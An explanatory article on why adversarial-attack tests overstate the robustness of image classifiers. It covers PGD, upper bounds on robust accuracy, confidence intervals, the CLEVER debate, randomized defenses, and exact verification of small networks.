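# Why tests with adversarial attacks overstate the robustness of machine learning models

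## What robust accuracy is and why an attack can only bound it from above

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the interest to work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They took pictures that a leading classifier recognized and changed the pixels so slightly that a person would usually see no difference. The classifier then gave the pictures different labels.

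*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary neural network classifies 94.78% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, but 0% under attack. Training against attacks raises accuracy under attack but somewhat lowers it on unchanged images. Across 98 CIFAR-10 models built to resist attacks, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found an average accuracy of 87.49% on unchanged images and 53.44% under attack.

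Figures such as 53.44% come from running attack programs and counting the images on which they fail. A program can fail on an image where a better one would have succeeded. The figure may therefore be too high, but it cannot be too low if the test is run correctly.

### The threat model

An adversarial example, as used here, is an input that someone has changed within an allowed limit so that the model misclassifies it. Gilmer and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, but most experimental papers consider only small changes to an existing input. The definition also requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

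In the most common CIFAR-10 test, the attacker's goal is to make the model predict any wrong class, and the attacker may change each pixel only within a limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any one of these numbers. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker may alter all 3,072 numbers, but none by more than 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The images within this limit form the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that the field chose such limits so that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. Any change in the predicted class inside the ball is therefore the model's error.

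A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes only a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping a design secret.

Researchers dispute whether this threat model resembles any real danger. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change, and that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Carlini and colleagues accept that the threat model matches real threats poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions too. The measurement problem arises even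 if one accepts the 8/255 rule as it stands.

### True robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy, written R, sets a stricter condition. Let h(x) be the class that the model assigns to image x, let y be the correct class, and let B(x) be the set of images that the threat model allows an attacker to make from x. For each test image i, define an indicator:

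r_i = 1 if h(x′) = y_i for every x′ in B(x_i), and r_i = 0 otherwise.

R is the average of these indicators over the n test images:

R = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n.

The unchanged image belongs to its own ball, so R cannot exceed clean accuracy. When the average is used to estimate robust accuracy on all the images a model might encounter, it also has sampling error. R depends on whether an adversarial example exists, not on what the attacker knows. White-box access matters only because it makes existing examples easier to find.

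Nobody can test every image in the ball, because there are too many. If the colour values stay whole numbers from 0 to 255, each can take up to 17 values within the limit, so a single ball can contain up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) notes that even a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit can have more than 10^200 neighbours.

The alternative is to treat the question as an optimization problem. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin of an altered image is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. Leaving ties aside, an adversarial example exists exactly when the maximum margin over the ball is above zero, so computing R means solving one maximization problem for every test image. These problems are non-convex. The margin can have many local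 maxima, and when an algorithm has found one, there is no general way to check whether a higher one exists. According to Croce and colleagues, exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Projected gradient descent

An attack is a program that searches the ball for an adversarial example but isn't guaranteed to find one. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made popular. For one image, PGD works as follows.

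1. Pick a random starting point inside the ball.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it rises as that probability falls.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each of the 3,072 values the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. This step needs white-box access.
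4. Keep only the sign of each rate, plus or minus, and move each value by a fixed step size in that direction.
5. Project the result back into the ball: return any value that has gone past its limit to the nearest allowed value, and keep it within the valid range for pixels.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

With α for the step size, L for the loss, ∇ for the gradient and Π for the projection, one round is

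x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ).

Suppose a colour value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 and may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The random start puts it at 125, and the step size is 2. If the sign is positive in the first two rounds, the value moves to 127 and then to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. Mądry and colleagues used this step size on CIFAR-10, with 20 rounds in their hardest PGD test. Testers often repeat the procedure from new random points. For instance, Durgule (2026) used three restarts in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* and kept the worst result for each image.

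There was some reason to think that PGD was close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were similar. They conjectured that other methods using only gradients would not do much better, but allowed that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. The experiment is weak evidence about whether such maxima exist, because PGD would rarely reach them from random starting points.

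PGD can also miss adversarial examples because it maximizes the loss, whereas an adversarial example is defined by which class scores highest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that an attack of this kind can miss an adversarial example even when it maximizes the loss perfectly. Suppose a model has three classes, and at one point in the ball it gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the two wrong classes 0.30 each. The cross-entropy is 0.92, and the prediction is correct. At another point, the correct class has 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.55, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. If these are the two highest peaks of the loss in the ball, a perfect maximizer returns the first point, which the model classifies correctly.

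### Why the attack figure is an upper bound

Let A(x_i) be the image that attack A returns for test image x_i. Set a_i = 1 if the model classifies both x_i and A(x_i) correctly, and a_i = 0 otherwise. The average of the a_i is the empirical robust accuracy, R_A, which papers usually report as "robust accuracy".

To prove that R ≤ R_A, suppose an image has r_i = 1. The model is then right everywhere in the ball B(x_i). Both x_i and A(x_i) lie in that ball, so a_i = 1 as well. Hence r_i ≤ a_i for every image, and averaging gives R ≤ R_A.

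The argument holds for any attack, strong or weak, as long as the attack respects the limit and the model is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. Croce and colleagues exclude randomized classifiers from their leaderboard partly because the definition of robust accuracy changes for such models.

The converse fails, because a_i = 1 establishes only that the model is right on two particular images. A found adversarial example is easy to check by subtracting the original, confirming that no value differs by more than 8/255, and running the model once. How the attack found it doesn't matter. After a failed search, the ball may contain no adversarial example or the search may have missed it, and the failure alone doesn't show which. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a work on text classifiers, therefore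 holds that a successful attack demonstrates vulnerability by itself, while a failed one should be reported with a description of the search. A failed attack can still raise confidence in a model, but only to the extent that there is independent reason to think the search was good.

The difference R_A − R, called the attack gap, is the share of inputs on which an adversarial example exists but attack A does not find it. R_A is enough to determine the gap only when it is 0%. R must then be 0% too, so the result for the ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested is exact for the images in the test. For any higher R_A, the gap could be anywhere from zero to R_A itself. Too few rounds, a badly chosen step size or gradient masking (gradients that do not lead to the adversarial examples that exist) can widen it. Gilmer and colleagues call the reported scores "potentially loose bounds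 (in the wrong direction)". An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but someone relying on a model wants to know the least it will achieve.

### Several attacks on one model

The measured accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues varied widely with the attack. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. An attack that takes a single gradient step reduced this to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. Accuracy was 86.0% when the attacker had to create the altered images using a separate, ordinarily trained copy of the network. The network and the allowed changes to the images were the same in every test, so R was also the same, and it was at most 45.8%.

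Results from several attacks can be combined by counting an image as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it. For attacks A and B, the combined indicator is the smaller of a_i and b_i. Its average is no higher than R_A or R_B, and it is still an upper bound on R because r_i is no larger than a_i or b_i. Adding an attack, however poor, therefore can't raise the figure. Carlini and colleagues accordingly advise taking the worst result for each image before averaging.

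In a hypothetical test set of ten images, the model misclassifies image 1 even without an attack. Adversarial examples exist for images 2 to 6 but not for images 7 to 10.

| Images | Correct when unchanged | Adversarial example exists | Attack A finds one | Attack B finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | – | – | – |
| 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
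| 6 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | yes | no | no | no |

Clean accuracy is 90% and R is 40%. The model still classifies six images correctly under attack A, so R_A is 60%, and seven under attack B, so R_B is 70%. Attack B is weaker overall, but it succeeds on image 5, where A fails, so the model classifies only 50% of the images correctly under both attacks. That is still 10 points above R because both attacks fail on image 6, even though an adversarial example for it exists. In a real test nobody has the third column, so the results for image 6 look the same as those for images 7 to 10.

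The same thing happens at full scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues. Separately, the attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. Together they reduced it to 44.04%, which on 10,000 test images means 24 fewer correctly classified images than the best single attack left.

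A later attack can also change which model looks best. On the public RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. A further attack lowered its score to 73.10%, below a rival's 73.71%. In a July 2026 comparison, Bunzel still gives the 75.28% and calls the model the most robust of its group. Mu and Lim warn that a ranking by R_A may differ from a ranking by R, because how well an attack works can depend on the model, for instance on whether its training used a similar attack. Even the corrected scores, 73.10% and 73.71%, are upper bounds, so they do not settle which model has the higher R.

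Certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no adversarial example exists, bounds R from below. It can be lower than R, because an input may be safe without anyone having proved it, but never higher. The two bounds are sometimes close. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein give a certified figure of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under their four attacks. But Croce and colleagues caution that certified figures are often far below R, especially for models trained without certification.

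## Why a confidence interval does not cover the missed attacks

Researchers sometimes report robust accuracy with a margin of error, for example 55% ± 1%. The margin usually reflects the limited number of test images, or the random choices that the attack makes. It does not account for adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. The true value in this example could be 50%, and testing more images would not reveal it.

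### The two parts of the error

The previous section defined R and R_A for a given set of test images. In this section they stand for the values over all the images that a model might encounter, and the test set is a random sample of n of them. Let M be the measured figure, the share of the n images that the model still classifies correctly after attack A. Its error is

M − R = (M − R_A) + (R_A − R).

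The first bracket is sampling error. It can be positive or negative, it averages to zero over many samples, and its typical size is √(R_A(1 − R_A)/n), so testing four times as many images halves that size. The second bracket is the attack gap. It is never negative for a deterministic model and a correctly run attack, and it does not depend on n, so it would remain even if the tester ran the attack on every possible image.

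Mu and Lim point out that ordinary accuracy is an unbiased estimator of a probability, and that known results such as Hoeffding's inequality limit its error. M has the same properties, but it estimates R_A. Whether the attack is good or bad, M falls within 1.36 points of R_A in at least 95% of samples of 10,000 images, by Hoeffding's inequality, but no such inequality limits how far M can be from R.

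An attack resembles a medical test that never gives a false alarm but overlooks some infected patients. Let C be clean accuracy and let s be the attack's success rate on vulnerable images, meaning those that the model classifies correctly when unchanged but for which an adversarial example exists. Then

R_A − R = (1 − s)(C − R).

Suppose C is 90% and R is 50%, so 40% of all images are vulnerable. If the attack succeeds on 35% of all images, s is 35/40, or 87.5%, and R_A is 55%. Medical researchers can estimate s for a diagnostic test by trying it on patients whose condition they already know. Estimating s for an attack requires images whose vulnerability is known by other means, such as exact verification of small networks.

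### How often the interval contains the true value

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is

M ± 1.96 · √(M(1 − M)/n).

Statisticians call it the Wald interval. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that it contains the proportion it estimates less reliably than textbooks suggest, even in samples they consider large enough. That defect is small here. With R_A at 55% and 100 images, the interval contains R_A in 94.4% of samples.

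The confidence interval contains R much less often. The table uses the invented case above, with R = 50% and R_A = 55%. The last column comes from the binomial distribution of the number of images that survive the attack.

| Test images | Interval if M is 55% | Attack gap, in standard errors | Share of samples whose interval contains R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.2% to 64.8% | 1.0 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% to 58.1% | 3.2 | 11% |
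| 10,000 | 54.0% to 56.0% | 10.1 | less than one in a trillion |

With 100 images, the interval contains R in 82% of samples only because it is nearly 20 points wide. Sampling error at this size is so large that M falls below R in 13% of samples. As n grows, the interval narrows around 55% and excludes 50%. Switching to the Wilson interval, a common replacement for the Wald interval, doesn't change this, because it includes 50% for exactly the same counts at n = 100 and n = 1,000.

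This can happen even when the gap is smaller than 5 points. If R were 54%, an interval based on 10,000 images, the size of the usual CIFAR-10 test set, would contain R in only 48% of samples.

Survey researchers call the same effect the Big Data Paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, a 2026 analysis of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, derives that the error measured in standard errors grows with √n if the tendency to respond has a fixed, nonzero correlation with voting preference and the share of the population sampled stays fixed. The third column of the table grows in the same way. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found a large instance of the effect in the Delphi-Facebook survey, which had so many respondents that its intervals were extremely narrow and had almost no chance of coming near the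 true vaccination rate.

A robustness test can be wrong even when its images are sampled at random, because the tester counts an image as safe if the attack fails on it. This error arises after sampling, unlike the bias in a survey that depends on who answers.

### Repeated runs of the attack

Another kind of error bar comes from running the attack several times with different random seeds. *Auto-ART* (2026), for example, reports uncertainty over five seeds. For PGD, the seed changes the attack's starting point. The spread of the results measures how much the measured robustness depends on the attack's random choices.

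Suppose that a vulnerable image has probability q of falling to one run of the attack from a random start. If the tester makes k independent restarts and counts the image as broken when any of them succeeds, the probability of missing it is

(1 − q)^k.

For q = 0.2, twenty restarts reduce this probability to about 1%. For q = 0.01, it is still 82% after twenty restarts and 37% after a hundred. For q = 0, it stays at 100% for any k. This last case can occur when a model's gradient is zero around an image. PGD then never leaves its starting point, so it succeeds only if the random start is already an adversarial example.

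In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, the model misclassifies 100 even without an attack and is truly robust on 500. Of the other 400, which are vulnerable, 350 have q = 0.5 and 50 have q = 0. The expected results are as follows.

| Restarts | Average robust accuracy | Standard deviation across repeats of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 56.1% | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 55.0% | 0.06 points |

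A tester who saw the last row could reasonably conclude that the attack had converged. It has converged, but to 55%, which is above the R of 50%. In general, restarts lower the figure only to R plus the share of images with q = 0.

The same limit applies to a common check on attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to verify that doubling an attack's iterations does not raise its success rate. If it does, the attack had not finished, so the check can expose a bad test. But an attack also passes if it fails for a reason that more iterations can't fix.

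If a hundred independent restarts of an attack all fail on an image, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that q, the chance that a single restart succeeds, is below about 3%. But q only describes how that attack behaves on the image, and an adversarial example can exist however small q is.

Repeated runs do not add test images either. *CÆNL* (2026), a work on choosing training data, attacked models from six seeds on 5,000 images and found that each model got at most one image right. It warns that pooling the predictions across seeds does not make them independent observations. Six results on the same image provide little information about images outside the test set, so a binomial interval with n = 30,000 would be too narrow even for R_A.

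### An attempt to estimate what attacks miss

If neither more images nor more runs measure the gap, a tester might try to estimate robustness without an attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score for this, called CLEVER, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It estimates the smallest change to an image that changes the model's prediction. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of that change, because a smaller one might also have worked. CLEVER is meant to estimate a lower bound, below which no adversarial example exists.

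The idea rests on slopes. Let g(x) be the model's score for the class it predicts minus its score for some other class. The prediction cannot switch to that class until g falls to zero. If g never falls by more than L per unit of distance near the original image x_0, then the image must move by at least

g(x_0) / L.

With a lead of 2 and a maximum slope of 4, for instance, every change smaller than 0.5 is safe. The maximum slope L is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest size of the gradient of g anywhere in a ball around the image. If L is known, the bound is guaranteed to hold. But finding L is again a hard maximization problem, so CLEVER estimates it statistically.

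1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the size of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 points.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory allows only three families of distribution as the limit for the maximum of many independent draws. The reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper end, as a function with bounded slopes requires.
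4. Use the fitted upper end as the estimate of L and divide g(x_0) by it. The score cannot exceed the radius of the ball, which Weng and colleagues set to 5.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of fit, rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for almost no images. This supports the distribution as a description of the sampled slopes, but it doesn't rule out much steeper slopes in places that random points almost never hit.

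In a second check, Weng and colleagues compared the score with actual attacks on 100 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a change that fooled the model. For two networks, the score exceeded that size on at most 4% of images. For a third, Inception-v3, it was too high on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the attacker's target class, when they used the Carlini-Wagner attack and measured Euclidean distance. They noted that the excess was usually small. A weaker attack, whose successful changes were several times larger, exposed none of these errors. The 25% is therefore only a minimum, because a better attack than Carlini-Wagner might expose more.

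Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The function

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

rounds every colour value up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, it leaves images with the usual 256 brightness levels unchanged, so any adversarial example stored in that form still fools the network. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps. Random points land on the flat parts, every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant. The score is then as high as it can be, for a network that has no defense at all.

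CLEVER's theory does not cover functions with jumps, an objection Goodfellow anticipated. He replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function continuous with bounded slopes. As the ramps become narrower, the chance that any sampled point lands on one approaches zero. The ramps would have to be very narrow for sampling to miss them all, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 512,000 sampled images give about 1.6 billion chances to hit one. The ramp version therefore refutes, in principle, the claim that CLEVER provides a bound, but such a function is unlikely to arise by chance in a real network.

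Goodfellow's more practical concern was that rounding in computer arithmetic can turn a very small gradient into exactly zero, for example when a unit in the network saturates. CLEVER does not flag this, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) argued in reply that the score is a white-box tool, so the tester can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the staircase normally when computing the prediction but treats it as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient. The paper tested this on an ImageNet network with two additions that mask gradients, which were reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and JPEG compression. Masking no longer raised the average score for the easiest class to reach, which was 0.142 without either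 addition, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with compression.

The experiment deals with the staircase example, but not the problem of silent failure. Weng and colleagues knew which component masked the gradients and that its output stayed close to its input. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knows about such a component and removes it. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much a tester can be expected to know. A tester who has found every source of masking could also repair the attack. CLEVER helps least when the masking is undiscovered, which is also when an attack's figure is most misleading.

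### An interval that does contain the true value

Economists call a number partially identified when even unlimited data of the same kind would only narrow it to a range. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, describes the approach as first asking what could be learned from an infinite sample, and then asking how much uncertainty a finite sample adds. With infinitely many images and attack A alone, a tester would know R_A exactly, but R could still be anything from 0 to R_A. That range is the identification region of R.

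*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes the related criticism that AutoAttack cannot distinguish a strong defense from a weak attack. The larger pool of attacks it proposes can lower the top of the region but cannot raise the bottom.

Raising the lower end of the region requires proofs. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, a verifier proves 300 safe, the model misclassifies 450 either unchanged or under attack, and 250 remain unresolved. The region then runs from 30%, the certified robust accuracy, which counts every unresolved image as unsafe, to 55%, the empirical figure, which counts every one as safe. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, study the same structure in surveys with missing answers, where counting every missing answer as 0 gives the lowest possible average and counting every one as 1 gives the highest.

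Both ends come from a sample, so both need widening. This is true of the certified end as well, because, as Carlini and colleagues stress, a proof about particular images guarantees nothing about any other image. Imbens and Manski's interval runs from

(certified figure) − c · (its standard error) to (empirical figure) + c · (its standard error).

For 95% confidence, c is about 1.645 when the region is wide, rather than the usual 1.96, because the true value can be close to only one end. Only an error at that end could exclude it, so the whole 5% risk can be assigned to that end. When the region is narrow, an error at either end could exclude the true value, and keeping c at 1.645 could lower the real confidence level to 90%. Imbens and Manski therefore let c rise smoothly to 1.96 as the region shrinks to a point.

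Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's general result depends on an unstated assumption about how precisely the region's width can be estimated, and he offered an alternative. A tester can instead extend the interval 1.96 standard errors beyond each estimated end of the region. In large samples, that interval contains the entire region at least 95% of the time.

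In the example, Imbens and Manski's interval runs from 27.6% to 57.6% with 1,000 images, and from 29.2% to 55.8% with 10,000 images if the proportions stay the same. More images narrow it towards a width of 25 points but not below, and a true value of 50% stays inside. The interval is useful when the bounds are close, as they are for the handwritten-digit classifier in the previous section, which has a certified figure of 93.32% and an attack figure of 93.96%. For the standard test set of 10,000 digits, the interval runs from 92.9% to 94.4%. The ordinary interval around the attack figure starts at 93.5%, above the certified figure.

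Without any proofs, the lower limit for R is 0. The tester can still state an upper limit with 95% confidence, which is 57.6% in the example with 1,000 images. This upper limit holds no matter how weak the attack was.

Assumptions can replace proofs, but stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Tamer cites this as the economist Charles Manski's "law of decreasing credibility". Suppose a tester in the invented case assumes that the attack succeeds on at least 90% of vulnerable images. With clean accuracy at 90%, the formula for the attack gap then puts R between 51.1% and 55%. This range is much narrower than 30% to 55%, but it excludes the true value of 50% because the attack actually succeeded on only 87.5% of vulnerable images, which the tester could not have learned from the test results.

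### When the figure can be too low

The inequality R ≤ R_A is guaranteed only when the model is deterministic, the attack stays inside the allowed region, and the labels are correct. If any of these conditions fails, the reported value R_A can be lower than the true value R.

The first condition fails for defenses that add random noise to each input. Unlike a deterministic model, a model with such a defense can classify the same altered image correctly on one submission and incorrectly on the next. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) argues that a fixed set of adversarial examples is therefore not meaningful for these models. The tester has to decide how many wrong answers make an image count as broken. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, by Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), considers the case where one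 is enough. If the model is right with probability p on each independent submission, it is right on all N submissions with probability p^N. For p = 0.95, this is 60% after ten submissions and 0.6% after a hundred.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured how much the rule for counting a break matters for DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. They ran the same type of attack on 256 CIFAR-10 images under two rules, with ten random draws for each image. Accuracy was 17.19% when a single wrong answer among the ten draws counted as a break, and 39.45% when the system took a majority vote over the ten.

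The right figure depends on the threat model. Kassis and colleagues argue that someone trying to get past a spam filter can often resubmit the same input freely, and the stricter rule suits that attacker. The stricter rule makes the model look weaker than it is against an attacker who has only one attempt. Separately, averaging over a model's randomness also affects how well the attack works.

The second condition can fail because of a programming error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists the correctness and consistency of attack code among what published comparisons have often failed to standardize. For instance, a program might measure each step's change from the previous image instead of from the original. Twenty steps of 2/255 could then add up to a change of 40/255, even though the stated limit is 8/255. The tester would count successes that the threat model forbids, unless they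 caught the error by comparing the altered images with the originals.

Such a comparison is less conclusive when the limit on the attack is a score for how similar two images look. Kassis and colleagues warn that if the threshold for this score is too loose, visibly altered images count as successful attacks, so the test underestimates robustness.

Wrong labels can raise or lower the figure. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a model that answers "cat" throughout the ball counts as wrong, while one that answers "dog" throughout counts as robust. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, they can shift the figure by at most one percentage point.

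## Exact measurements on networks small enough to verify

For a small neural network, a program called a complete verifier can, given enough time, either find an adversarial example for an image or prove that none exists. A tester who runs it on every test image knows R exactly and can count the vulnerable images that an attack missed, which is the most direct evidence of the size of the attack gap.

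### How a verifier checks one image

Most verifiers are designed for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU takes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs

y = max(x, 0).

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translated such networks into mixed-integer linear programs. A program of this kind asks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, where some of the numbers must be whole. The weighted sums in a network are already linear. So is the limit on the attacker, which only requires each pixel to stay within a distance ε of its original value. The ReLU is not linear, because it has a kink at zero. To describe it, the translation adds a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. If x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU is equivalent to four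 inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ x − l · (1 − a).

With a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. A final condition requires some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. If a solution exists, its pixel values are an adversarial example. Otherwise, the image is safe.

The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. The relaxed program allows everything the real network can do and more, so if it has no solution, the image is safe. Otherwise the solver picks one ReLU and treats a = 0 and a = 1 as separate cases. It keeps splitting until it finds an adversarial example or rules out every case.

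Each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier avoids some by first working out which ReLUs can't change state. Suppose a unit computes 2p − q, and within the allowed changes p stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.1 and 0.3. The result is then always positive, between 0.5 and 1.1, so this ReLU passes it on unchanged and needs no variable a. In one network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, this step left only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs undecided for an average image. The solver finished more than 95% of the images without a single split, and the average time per image was 3.5 seconds.

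Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, treats the same question as a constraint problem. The user states that no image within distance δ of the original gets a different label, and Reluplex either confirms this or returns a counterexample. Repeating the query with different values of δ narrows down the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Incomplete verifiers are faster because they examine only a relaxed version of the network. They can prove that some images are safe but leave others undecided. A complete verifier also leaves an image undecided if it reaches its time limit.

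### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed adversarial example is easy to check, but an algorithm that quickly solved every case would also quickly solve every other problem in NP, including many for which researchers have found no fast algorithm after decades of trying.

The usual way to prove such a result is to hide a known hard problem inside a network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks that do this for 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of logical clauses true at the same time. Each input of the network stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x1 or x2 or not x3", for instance, can become the ReLU

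max(0, x3 − x1 − x2),

which equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network then checks that all these units are zero. A second output checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1, for which the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is useful, since it is zero at both ends and positive in between. An input that passes both checks exists only if the clauses have a solution.

The result also applies to attacks. An attack that was always fast and never missed an adversarial example would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. If they are right, every fast attack has a nonzero gap on some network. The result doesn't establish how large the gap is on the networks people train.

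NP-completeness is also a worst-case result. Four of the verifiers in the competition solved all 100 of its 3-SAT problems, whose networks encode up to 100 variables.

### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their verifier on the same images from MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits. On five combinations of network and radius, the verifier resolved all 10,000 test images. The table shows their error rates as accuracies. The last column gives s from the previous section, the share of vulnerable images on which the attack succeeds. The convolutional networks share one architecture and were all trained with a method that makes proofs easier. The fully connected network was trained on adversarial examples from PGD.

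| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (R_A) | Exact robust accuracy (R) | Attack gap, in points | PGD's success rate (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 | 89% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 | 88% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 | 82% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 | 79% |
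| Convolutional | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 | 57% |

In the last row, PGD missed adversarial examples for 976 images. A tester with only the PGD result would have reported 60.78%, with a 95% interval from 59.8% to 61.7%. The true value for the same set of images is 51.02%, 20 standard errors lower. An assumption that PGD succeeds on at least 90% of vulnerable images, like the one in the previous section, would have been wrong in all five rows.

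A radius of 0.4 is extreme on a scale from 0 to 1, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. At 0.1, the gap was below one point in both cases, mainly because few images were vulnerable, but PGD still missed more than a tenth of those. These figures are all for one version of PGD, and a version with more steps or restarts might have found some of the missed examples.

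The verifier also handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at the usual radius of 8/255, leaving only 0.31% of the images unresolved. PGD gave a robust accuracy of 23.48%, while the true figure was between 22.40% and 22.71%, so PGD missed roughly a fifth of the vulnerable images. But the network classified only 27.07% of unchanged images correctly, so few could count as vulnerable.

PGD also exaggerated the difference between two networks. At radius 0.3, a larger convolutional network had 80.30% accuracy under PGD, 3.0 points above the smaller one in the table. Its true accuracy at that radius is between 75.81% and 75.88%, which reduces the lead to about 1.6 points.

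Tjeng and colleagues then looked at which images PGD misses when it runs from one random start per image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the radius of the ball. They explain this with basins of attraction. A run of PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which its steps lead to an adversarial example. If the nearest example is just inside the edge of the ball, adversarial examples probably fill only a small part of the ball, and few starting points lead to them.

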